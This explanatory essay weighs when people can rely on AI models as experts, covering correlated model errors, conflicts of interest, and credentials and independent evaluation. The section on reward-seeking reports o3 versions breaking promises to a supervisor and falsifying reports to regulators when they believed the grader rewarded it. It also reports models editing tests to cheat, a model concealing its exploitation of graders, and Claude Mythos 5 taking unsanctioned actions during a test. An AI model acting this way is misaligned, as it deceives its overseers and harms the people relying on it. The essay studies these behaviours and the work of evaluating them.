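A bias that affects a whole field is worse, because consulting more of its experts won't reveal it. If a discipline has excluded people with a certain viewpoint, everyone left in it may overlook the same evidence. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that such a bias makes every expert assert a claim whether or not it is true, and that otherwise they judge independently and as accurately as Adams. A novice who starts from even odds should be about 90 percent confident in the claim after hearing three experts endorse it, but only about 75 percent confident after hearing ten. Ten independent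 experts of this quality would all endorse a true claim only 11 percent of the time, so their unanimity suggests that they share the bias. This doesn't apply to easy questions, on which good experts nearly always agree because they are nearly always right.

### Why models make the same mistakes

Developers train language models on overlapping collections of text, using similar network designs and methods. They also train some models on text written by other models, which can pass on mistakes. Two models can therefore agree because they make the same mistakes, even if neither has had access to the other's answers.

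Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often more than 350 models make the same mistakes. Accurate models often agree because they are both right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair had got wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the two gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another set the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. Better models may therefore be less able to catch each other's remaining mistakes.

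The overlap can be larger in specialised subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

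Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems (5.2 percent), more than twice the rate predicted from the pairwise correlations.

Some answers are counted as shared errors only because the test is flawed, and *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes models agreeing on such an answer. These cases probably inflate the measured rate of shared errors somewhat, but they can't explain why models from the same company share more errors than other models do.

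### Repeated samples from one model

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently each time. Taking the most common of many answers removes random errors, but not a misconception that affects every attempt.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed experiments in which models answered each question 50 times. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80 percent of its attempts for 77 percent of the questions. These consistent answers were right 52 percent of the time, hardly better than the 48 percent for all its majority answers. Consistency was more informative for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it reasoned step by step. Its consistent answers were right 72 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent overall.

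These models are old, and the figures for newer ones may differ. But when a user asks the same chatbot a question again, getting the same answer is weak evidence that it is right, while getting a conflicting answer is a useful warning, since the two can't both be right.

### Agreement between different models

Asking different models works best when a question has many possible wrong answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had one model produce twelve solutions to each problem and compared ways of choosing among them. On 30 competition problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the model's most common answer was right 36.7 percent of the time, while the answer favoured by four models from different developers was right 56.7 percent of the time. Unrelated mistakes seldom produce the same number, so a number that several models reach is probably right. On four-option science questions,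 the advantage was only 2.6 percentage points and could have been due to chance.

Liu also counted how often the whole panel agreed on the same wrong answer. This never happened on the competition problems, but it did on 3 percent of the science questions and 14.3 percent of a broader set of multiple-choice questions. A patient who asks several chatbots "Is this mole dangerous?" gives them few ways to disagree, so she would learn more from their agreement if she asked each one what the mole is.

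Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel is worth. Nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If *k* models have an average error correlation of *r*, the effective number of votes is:

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent models. Their unanimity was still useful, because the majority was wrong 36.9 percent of the time when at least one model dissented. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people, so some of the models' errors may have been defensible readings.

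Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p* and *q*, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the rate is:

*pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

Suppose two models each accept 20 percent of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is 0.36. They will then both accept the same false claim 9.8 percent of the time. Replacing one model with a less similar one that reduces the correlation to 0.26 lowers this rate to 8.2 percent. Replacing it with a more accurate model that accepts only 10 percent of false claims lowers the rate to 6.3 percent, even with the correlation still at 0.36. In one experiment that read the models' verdicts from their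 internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation by the same 0.10, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another way of reading the verdicts, the rate rose slightly.

Choosing models by how differently they behave may work better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that panels selected for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels on all ten benchmarks. The reduction ranged from 0.18 to 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions. The largest reduction was on a very hard test, where the diverse panels also left more questions unanswered.

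A novice can detect some shared errors by asking both models about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. If both models accept "61 is smaller than 72" and also "61 is larger than 72", they must share an error. Gorbett and colleagues use this check to set a minimum on the rate of shared errors without knowing the right answers. The check misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

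Forecasting bots seem to be especially poor checks on one another. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Someone who doubts a bot's estimate that a bank has a 5 percent chance of failing would therefore gain little by asking two more bots.

### A model and a person

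People and AI models learn from different experiences, and their mistakes overlap only partly. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared them on 3,957 questions, such as whether a statement was true or an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Claude Sonnet's and Gemini's errors. The human answers came from groups of three paid online raters and were right 62.5 percent of the time. Sonnet was right 65.3 percent of the time, and at least one of the human and Sonnet answers was right on 78 percent of the questions.

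These figures give a rough estimate of how much a person's agreement raises the chance that Sonnet is right. If every case in which both were wrong counts as agreement, Sonnet was right 69 percent of the time when the raters agreed with it. This is a minimum, since two wrong answers sometimes differ. The gain over 65 percent is small partly because the researchers had chosen questions that both people and models found hard.

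The gain nearly disappeared when raters saw the model's suggestions before answering. Raters who chose among three candidate answers from Sonnet were right on only 20.6 percent of the questions it got wrong, compared with 36.7 percent for raters without help. By the same estimate, their agreement raised the chance that Sonnet was right from 65.3 to 66.5 percent. The study compared separate conditions and wasn't designed to prove that the assistance caused the difference, but a rater influenced by the model is much like Brown, who was partly influenced.

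*Tool and Trainer?*, by contrast, reports that people who had AI help while diagnosing cancer shared fewer errors with one another. But they may still have shared errors with the AI, which this result doesn't measure.

How much people's and models' errors overlap depends on the task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found one task on which they hardly overlapped. In forecasting, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and model errors were positively correlated, and that prompting models to reason differently didn't reliably change this. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) cites research in which people's decisions were more correlated with other people's than with machines'. A doctor who wants a second opinion may therefore learn more from a model than from a colleague, if the model is about as accurate.

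That condition matters because independence alone doesn't make a source worth consulting. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), two specially trained models and a majority of 48 experts judged 89 pitches for management research. The experts correctly judged 43 percent of the pitches that the models got right and 39 percent of those the models got wrong, so their errors were almost unrelated. But overall the experts were right only 42 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the models.

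A patient who wants her doctor to check a chatbot's answer should describe her symptoms and hear the doctor's opinion before she mentions what the chatbot said. She should also ask whether the doctor has already consulted a chatbot, in case both opinions came from the same model.

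## Motives and conflicts of interest

Two doctors who have never met may recommend the same drug because its manufacturer pays them both. Each may know more about the drug and its weaknesses than almost anyone else. Because they are competent, they probably know the truth, but a patient also needs reason to think they will tell her.

Di Nucci (2025), in *Trusting Experts?*, argues that someone "in pharma's pocket" is no true expert, because a corrupt adviser's advice no longer reliably follows the evidence. On Goldman's definition the adviser is still an expert, since a bribe doesn't remove her knowledge or skill. This disagreement doesn't matter to a patient, because a doctor who would recommend a drug whatever the evidence gives the patient no reason to take it. Di Nucci also mentions a harder case, in which researchers do legitimate work but a company's funding determines what they study.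 All their findings about the company's drug may be true while a cheaper drug goes untested.

### How interests count as evidence

Goldman holds that a novice is justified in placing greater trust in one of two rival experts if she has excellent evidence that the other is biased, no such evidence about the first, and no other basis for preferring either. Interests can distort an expert's opinions even when she is sincere. Goldman's example is a witness whom defence lawyers regularly hire. Her income depends on her reputation for giving strong testimony, and this dependence may affect how she sees the evidence.

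Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Friedberg and colleagues examined published reports on new cancer drugs. They found that 38 percent of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies.

Suppose that the company-funded and nonprofit-funded reports covered equally good drugs, that the nonprofit-funded reports were all correct, and that the company-funded reports never criticised a good drug. Then out of every 100 drugs in the company-funded reports, 38 deserved an unfavourable conclusion but only 5 received one. The other 95 reports covered 62 good drugs and 33 bad ones, so reading one of them would raise a patient's confidence that the drug was good only from 62 to 65 percent. An unfavourable report from a company would be much stronger evidence, because it goes against the company's interest.

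The first assumption may be false. Companies might mostly pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well, and their reports could all be accurate. The two percentages therefore don't show how much of the difference came from bias. But a patient who doesn't know the explanation has good reason to look for a study with a different sponsor.

Goldman thinks information about experts' interests is often among the easier kinds for a novice to get. It helps less when both experts have something to gain, or when a whole field does. Researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for money may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders, and a novice will find the exaggeration hard to detect.

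### Trust and reliance

Many philosophers think a person's motives distinguish trusting her from merely relying on her. In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier (1986) gives the example of Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down. For Baier, trusting someone means depending on her goodwill, which gives her the opportunity to betray you. People often do both. A customer may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits to keep poisoned food off the shelves, and also trust him not to want his customers harmed.

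Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, contrasts a burglar with a patient. The burglar relies on a homeowner to leave her house at nine every Monday, but it would be odd to say he trusts her to. The patient, who is in pain, trusts the doctor who has treated him for fifteen years. Hatherley concludes that people can rely on AI systems but can't trust them, because they have no goodwill or any other motivation and can't appropriately be blamed.

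Ryan reaches the same conclusion in *In AI We Trust* (2020) by comparing three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trusting someone means predicting what she will do, whatever her motive. The affective account adds that she acts from goodwill, and the normative account adds that she acts from a commitment to do what she ought to. According to Ryan, AI systems satisfy only the rational account, which he thinks describes reliance rather than trust.

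Others define trust more broadly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Karen Jones's view that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". She counts firms as having wills, so on her view a patient could trust the company behind a chatbot even if the chatbot is only machinery. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a form of trust that people can also have in objects, in which they stop questioning whether something will do its job, as when a climber stops thinking about her rope. Many people probably trust chatbots in this way. But a climber can also trust a rotten rope in this way, so having the attitude doesn't show that it is justified.

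Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, replies to Hatherley that it matters little whether medical AI can be trustworthy in the sense that people are, because people mostly care whether its outputs are accurate and consistent. Mainz compares Hatherley's complaint to criticising a vintage sports car for not loving its owner back. Duede, following the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, also separates an expert's reliability from trust in her, so someone can ask whether she is reliable without settling whether to trust her.

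Mainz is right that justified belief doesn't require goodwill. A forecaster who cares only about prize money can be an excellent source. A kind doctor may hide a bad prognosis to spare her patient's feelings. A novice needs reason to think that what a source says depends on what is true. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, uses a distinction by the psychologists Malle and Ullman between performance trust, which concerns whether someone is capable and reliable, and moral trust, which concerns whether she is sincere and ethical. Sincerity clearly bears on belief, even though it is part of moral trust.

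Motives also help to show how long a source will stay reliable. A burglar may rely on a homeowner's working hours, but she won't tell him if they change. A doctor who cares about her patient will tell him when her earlier advice no longer applies. If a source has been accurate while accuracy was profitable, its record is a poor guide to how accurate it will be when a false answer is more profitable. The dispute over the word "trust" therefore makes little difference to what people should believe, but they still need to know what an AI system's answers depend on.

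### The developer's interests

A chatbot's developer chooses its training data, the behaviour to reward, and often the instructions that accompany each conversation. Suppose the maker of a heart drug pays the developer to have the chatbot recommend that drug first. The chatbot gains nothing, but a patient has the same reason to doubt its advice as if her cardiologist had taken the money. The payment also affects every user who asks about heart drugs, not just one cardiologist's patients.

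Political interests can create similar conflicts. A developer that wants a government's contracts, or its permission to operate, has a reason to soften answers about that government. Every developer also has a stake in what its chatbot says about AI regulation. These interests are grounds for caution, but they don't show that any developer has acted on them.

A developer's desire for profit can also favour accuracy, as with Baier's shopkeeper, but mainly where customers notice mistakes. People who eat poisoned food fall ill, while a patient who takes the slightly worse of two drugs will probably never find out. The profit motive is therefore a weak safeguard for a novice, who most needs an honest source when she can't detect errors herself.

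In an interview with Nguyen published by the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, the host warns that unquestioning trust in technology leaves people at the mercy of powerful corporations. A developer can change a chatbot overnight without telling its users, whereas a climber's rope belongs to her once she has bought it.

Researchers can test for some kinds of favouritism. For example, they could invent a drug, give a chatbot made-up trial results for it, and vary only the manufacturer's name. If the chatbot recommends the drug more often when the manufacturer is one of the developer's business partners, its advice depends on something other than the trial results. A test with a real drug would be harder to interpret because the manufacturer's record may be relevant evidence.

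### When training rewards pleasing the grader

Training can also give a model a tendency that serves nobody's interests, including the developer's. In reinforcement learning, a person, another model or a program scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Suppose a grader marks a model's answers to 100 medical questions using an answer key that contains 5 mistakes. A model that gives the true answers scores 95, while one that predicts the key's answers scores 100, so training favours the second. If the key had no mistakes, both would score 100, and their scores would not lead training to favour either. When the graders are people who like agreement, the same process can produce sycophancy.

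*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

Such examples are striking, but a systematic measurement needs more than telling a model what its grader wants, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise a test. The researchers, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed models' beliefs by further training:

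1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, according to which the grader rewards one kind of behaviour and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents in which the two parties' preferences were reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each did what the grader supposedly rewarded and what the other party supposedly wanted.

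The two copies of a model will behave alike if the preferences make no difference to it. If the model follows the grader, the copies will behave differently, each in the way its own documents say the grader rewards. Describing two opposed parties prevents a misunderstanding from early trials, in which a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership had read that European law favoured a certain style of code and inferred that the leadership must favour it too.

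In the most important test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its coding task. The researchers tested an early and a late version of o3 from the same training run, neither of which had received safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task (%) | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty (%) |
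|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

The difference between the two conditions grew from 16 points to 78. The 87 percent was close to the late version's rate before it read any of the documents, so the main effect came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. Someone who had seen the model only when it held that belief would have seen it keep its promise 91 percent of the time and might have concluded it was honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

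The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also describes experiments with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four versions of o3, the tendency to side with the grader generally rose during training, while preferences between the other parties changed much less. The researchers then tested a model that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained it on coding tasks. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. For a second model that had learned to cheat, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

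To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified which party each model had learned to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users sided slightly more with the grader than with users.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short pieces of programming. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The results still show that a model's honesty can depend heavily on what it believes a grader wants, so nobody can safely infer from such a model's good behaviour in a test that it will be honest with a patient when it believes no one is grading it. The results don't show that the o3 released to the public behaved like this, or that chatbots mislead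 patients to please a grader.

### Finding out a model's incentives

A patient can often work out what might tempt a doctor. She knows what money, pride and fear of blame do to people, and she can ask who funds the doctor's research. Kim (2024), in *Can AI become an Expert?*, argues that human experts lie too, but their lies reveal their intentions and desires, whereas people can't tell even roughly when an AI system will deceive them or why.

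This is too pessimistic about researchers. Højmark and colleagues could predict that the late version of o3 would break its promise far more often if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. It also exaggerates how well people understand each other, since a doctor may not notice how a company's hospitality has affected her judgement. But Kim's point applies to the patient. A patient can find out that a company sells a chatbot, much as she can find out who employs her doctor. She usually can't see how the company graded the chatbot's answers in training, and even the company may not know what the chatbot learned from the grades.

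Asking a chatbot about its motives won't settle what they are. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that exploits the biases of the models used to grade it and conceals this. They meant it for auditors to practise on, after four teams of researchers had investigated an earlier model of the same kind. In an online discussion, one of the researchers behind *Measuring Reward Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* suggested that its method might also detect secret loyalties, hidden tendencies to serve a particular person or organisation, though the team had not yet tried this. For now, a patient has to depend on someone with the access and skill to run such tests, preferably someone the developer doesn't pay.

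### Whether a machine without interests is impartial

A chatbot has no mortgage to pay and accepts no free meals from drug companies, so it lacks some common causes of human bias. This is a real advantage. But even if a chatbot has no motives at all, as Hatherley holds, it can still favour someone's interests. A butcher's scale that adds 50 grams to every reading has no motives either, but it earns the butcher extra money.

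A chatbot can be biased without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer with no connection to the drug industry trains a model on published research. If most of what researchers have written about a drug consists of company-funded reports that are too favourable, the model may repeat their conclusions. A patient might then prefer the chatbot to her doctor because no drug company funds it, yet still get the company's view of the drug.

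The experiments on reward-seeking also cast doubt on the premise. The late version of o3 may have had no desires, but its belief about the grader affected its honesty much as the prospect of a bonus might affect an employee's. So even if a diagnostic model has nothing to gain, a hospital considering it should ask for evidence that the model's recommendations stay the same when only the sponsor or the expected grade changes.

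## Credentials, outside appraisal and responsibility

A hospital can ask a developer for evidence of this kind, but a patient usually can't. Patients have the same difficulty with surgeons, and normally rely on a credential instead. A licence means that people able to judge the surgeon's competence have approved it and can withdraw their approval.

### How a licence works as evidence

A licence is evidence that a doctor is competent only if competent doctors are more likely to have one than incompetent doctors. Suppose 700 of 1,000 candidates are competent, and 95 percent of the competent ones pass an exam, as do 20 percent of the others. Then 665 competent and 60 incompetent candidates pass. A patient who knows only that her doctor passed can be 92 percent confident that he is competent, compared with 70 percent before. She needs no medical knowledge to draw this conclusion, but she needs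 some reason to think the examiners can tell competent candidates from incompetent ones.

Medicine combines several such filters. The details differ between countries, but each stage adds something for the patient:

- *Training.* Teachers watch students for years, and later supervise them as they treat patients. They see mistakes that no written exam would reveal, though they may hesitate to fail a student they like.
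- *Examination.* Every candidate faces the same standard, and the examiners usually have no personal tie to them. This corrects for lenient teachers, but only for skills that an exam can test.
- *Licensing.* A board checks that the degree and exam results are genuine and puts the doctor's name on a public register. The patient can rule out an impostor in a few minutes.
- *Review.* Hospitals monitor complications, and colleagues discuss cases that went badly. Review shows how a doctor performs now, whereas her exam results may be thirty years old.
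- *Sanction.* The board can suspend or revoke a licence, so a valid licence also suggests that nobody has proved serious misconduct.

Sanctions protect patients only if boards use them. Suppose 5 of every 100 licensed doctors become dangerous as they get older. If the board removes four of them, the share of doctors who are safe rises from 95 percent to 99 percent (95 of the remaining 96). The threat of losing a licence may also make the other doctors more careful.

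### Ross's model for opaque AI

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, argues that patients trust doctors because of institutions like these, not because they understand doctors' reasoning or have faith in their goodness. She thinks people want transparency in AI mainly as a sign of trustworthiness, so they could responsibly rely on an opaque system if institutions could verify its trustworthiness in some other way. She sees no special reason to ban opaque AI from all important decisions when societies already rely on experts whose reasoning most people can't follow.

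Hardwig's layperson may defer to an expert when she hasn't made the inquiry herself, couldn't make it, and can't assess the expert's evidence. Ross adapts these into three conditions for using an opaque model:

1. Neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the scale on which the opaque model will do it.
2. No transparent model could practically do the task.
3. Nobody can explain the opaque model satisfactorily in the time that the task allows.

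The second condition would rule out an opaque model for predicting deaths from pneumonia if a simple formula did just as well. The third is meant for models that people can't explain, so a developer who could explain a model but doesn't want to pay for the work fails the condition. Ross accepts that many opaque systems already in use would not qualify.

These conditions help to decide when giving up transparency is worthwhile, but they don't show that a model's answers are right. A network that predicted earthquakes from photographs of clouds might meet all three and still be useless. The grounds for trusting a model's answers therefore have to come mostly from the verifying institutions, and Ross is tentative about this part. She says that people have learned to rely on human credentials through a long history of success, while AI's history is short and chequered. She suggests that it might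 be possible to count epochs, a network's passes through its training data, instead of years. That seems a mistake, because a thousand passes through the same scans don't show whether the models a regulator approves go on to do well. The regulator needs outcomes from approved models, and it may get these faster than a medical board gets them from doctors, since a model can assess more patients in a week than a doctor sees in a year.

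Ross also recommends building several independent models and relying on them when they agree. Their agreement is less reassuring than agreement among doctors would be, because there is evidence that models share errors.

Her comparison doesn't require AI systems to be experts in the full sense. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) assumes that AI systems lack the intentions that testimony usually requires, but argues that philosophers can still reason about them as if they were human testifiers. He illustrates the method with Ross's work on deference. The comparison can mislead, though, if AI systems lack something that makes human credentials work.

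### Kim's objections

Kim thinks AI systems lack three such things. The first is a mental model shared with the people who rely on them. Kim uses an example from the philosopher David Danks, in which a ball rolls into the road. Most drivers slow down because a child may be running after it. A self-driving car might treat the ball only as an obstacle and swerve round it at full speed. Its passengers, who expected it to slow down as they would, would discover the difference only when a child might already be in danger.

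A current language model can write that a child may follow the ball, so its users have more information than those passengers. But stated reasons can leave out what produced an answer, and a car controlled by the model might not slow down even if the model writes that sentence. An examiner can check whether it does by testing the car on many roads, with and without balls. This requires no shared mental model, although the examiner's idea of what a driver should notice will influence which tests she thinks of.

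Kim's second objection is that even specialists can judge only the accuracy of an opaque system, whereas they can review a colleague's reasoning. This objection applies to AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go that, as Kim describes it, gives each possible move's chance of winning without explanation. It no longer applies to systems that write out arguments. An oncologist can review a chatbot's case for a treatment much as she would a colleague's, and reject it if it ignores a relevant trial.

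Such a review may be enough for one answer, but a credential has to cover answers that nobody has seen yet. The examiner therefore also needs to know whether the system will reason equally well next time. A few well-argued cases are good evidence of this for a doctor but weaker evidence for a chatbot, because the chatbot's argument may not be what led to its answer. Kim's objection therefore still has some force against credentials.

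The third objection concerns responsibility. Kim follows the philosophers van de Poel and Sand in dividing it into two kinds. Backward-looking responsibility covers blame and liability for past harm. Forward-looking responsibility consists of duties and virtues, such as intellectual honesty, that guide an expert while she forms and communicates a judgement. Kim takes it for granted that neither developers nor users have forward-looking responsibility on a system's behalf.

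One of Kim's examples, taken from the philosopher Hugh Desmond, is a weather forecaster who must decide how to announce a possible hurricane. If she stresses the worst case, people will prepare, but if she does so too often, they will stop listening. She has to consider what her audience will do as well as get the probability right.

Developers do make decisions of this sort, but in advance. They can train a chatbot to mention every rare side effect or only the serious ones, and they are responsible for that policy. A doctor can also adapt her warning to a particular anxious patient and answer for that decision. A chatbot can adapt its warning too, but no person makes that individual judgement. For a patient deciding whether to believe the warning, it matters more that someone has tested whether such warnings are well judged than that a person answers for this one.

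### Liability

Backward-looking responsibility is easier to arrange, because the party that pays for a mistake doesn't have to be the one that made it. A hospital can compensate a patient for a nurse's error, and a developer can likewise compensate a patient for a model's error.

A developer's willingness to accept liability can also be evidence about its model. Suppose two developers each charge £5 million a year for a model that handles a million prescriptions a year, and each serious error costs £100,000 in damages. The first developer's model makes one such error in 100,000 prescriptions, so accepting liability would cost it about £1 million a year. The second's makes one in 10,000, which would cost about £10 million, twice the fee. If both know their error rates, only the first can afford to accept liability. A patient who knows no pharmacology could then learn something about the models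 by checking which developer accepted it.

The signal fails if injured patients seldom notice the error or can't prove it in court. It also fails when the contract makes the doctor liable for following the model's advice. The developer then risks nothing, and the doctor has good reason to check the advice but may be unable to. Countries divide liability between developers, hospitals and doctors differently, so a patient would need to ask who would pay if the model were wrong.

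### Clearing a model for medical use

Regulators commonly treat diagnostic software as a medical device. In the US, the riskiest devices normally need direct evidence that they are safe and effective, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many others after the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Clearance therefore doesn't always mean that a trial has shown that patients benefit. It also covers only a stated use, so a program cleared only for finding strokes on head scans isn't cleared for finding tumours on them. A general chatbot may answer questions about the same scans without having gone through this process.

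Regulators could instead give models the exams that doctors take, but those exams leave some skills untested because people who pass usually have them. A student who can answer hundreds of questions about doses, for example, has nearly always also learned to ask what a patient weighs. A model may pass without having learned to ask, since exam questions usually supply the details needed to answer them. In the abstention tests, models almost never declined to answer when a medical question lacked such details. A pass is therefore weaker evidence about a model than about a student, and testers should also watch the model deal with patients who forget symptoms or describe them badly.

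A licence covers a person whose skills normally change slowly, but a developer can replace an AI model overnight and keep its name, or change the instructions and documents it works with. Even if the new version gets the same score, it can make very different mistakes. Suppose the old and new versions of a diagnostic model are each right in 900 of 1,000 test cases. If their mistakes don't overlap, the new version misdiagnoses 100 cases that the old one diagnosed correctly.

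Approval should therefore apply to a particular version in a particular set-up. The FDA can also authorise a plan for future changes, which states what the maker may alter and how it must test the result. This avoids a full new application for every update, but it works best for foreseeable changes.

### Who appraises general-purpose models

Most public information about a new chatbot comes from its developer. A system card, usually published when a model is released, describes the model's abilities, the tests it underwent and its known faults. Developers know their models better than anyone and sometimes report unflattering results, but they are assessing their own work and choose both the tests and the wording.

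Government institutes run their own tests. In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic uses on its general-release models were off, so this is not an estimate of how often such actions happen in ordinary use. The institute published the results itself, so the public didn't have to rely on Anthropic to disclose them.

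Independent evaluators are a third source. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that assesses the most advanced models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and which assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. It also named the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise and to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they evaluate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the METR team has six members, and Anthropic can still require them to redact certain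 sensitive findings.

### What METR could and could not confirm

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much such an appraisal can establish. In August 2026, Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026), part of which concerns misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend. The argument in that part rests on a series of claims, including that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. It also lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, notes that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed that a gap in its safety classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

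METR's appraisal of this part appeared in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

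A reviewer who relies on a company's own report can find gaps in the argument, but can't discover a fact that the company has missed or left out. METR took on this review before Anthropic announced the wider access for evaluators, and expected later reviews to have different terms.

In November, METR published work based on much greater access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risks of models doing AI research, agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The evidence is in a companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found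 most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Greater access thus gave METR better reasons for its conclusions, but readers mostly have to take those reasons on trust.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she audited would normally have a conflict of interest.

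These ties are a reason to discount METR's favourable conclusions somewhat. Its unfavourable ones deserve more weight, as a company-funded report does when it criticises the company's drug. The complaint about authority is harder to answer. A medical board can stop a doctor from practising, while METR can only publish its findings, which are subject to redaction.

A more basic difficulty, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify. Cotra, who works in third-party evaluation, thinks evaluators should therefore produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Outside scientists would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but they could judge the evaluators' reasoning and notice if a company had hired lenient ones. The November redactions show how far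 a company's secrecy can limit this scrutiny.

Reviews of this kind assess the risk of catastrophe, so a patient would be wrong to treat them as a medical licence. A model that poses almost no such risk might still recommend the wrong dose.

### Whether novices can use any of this

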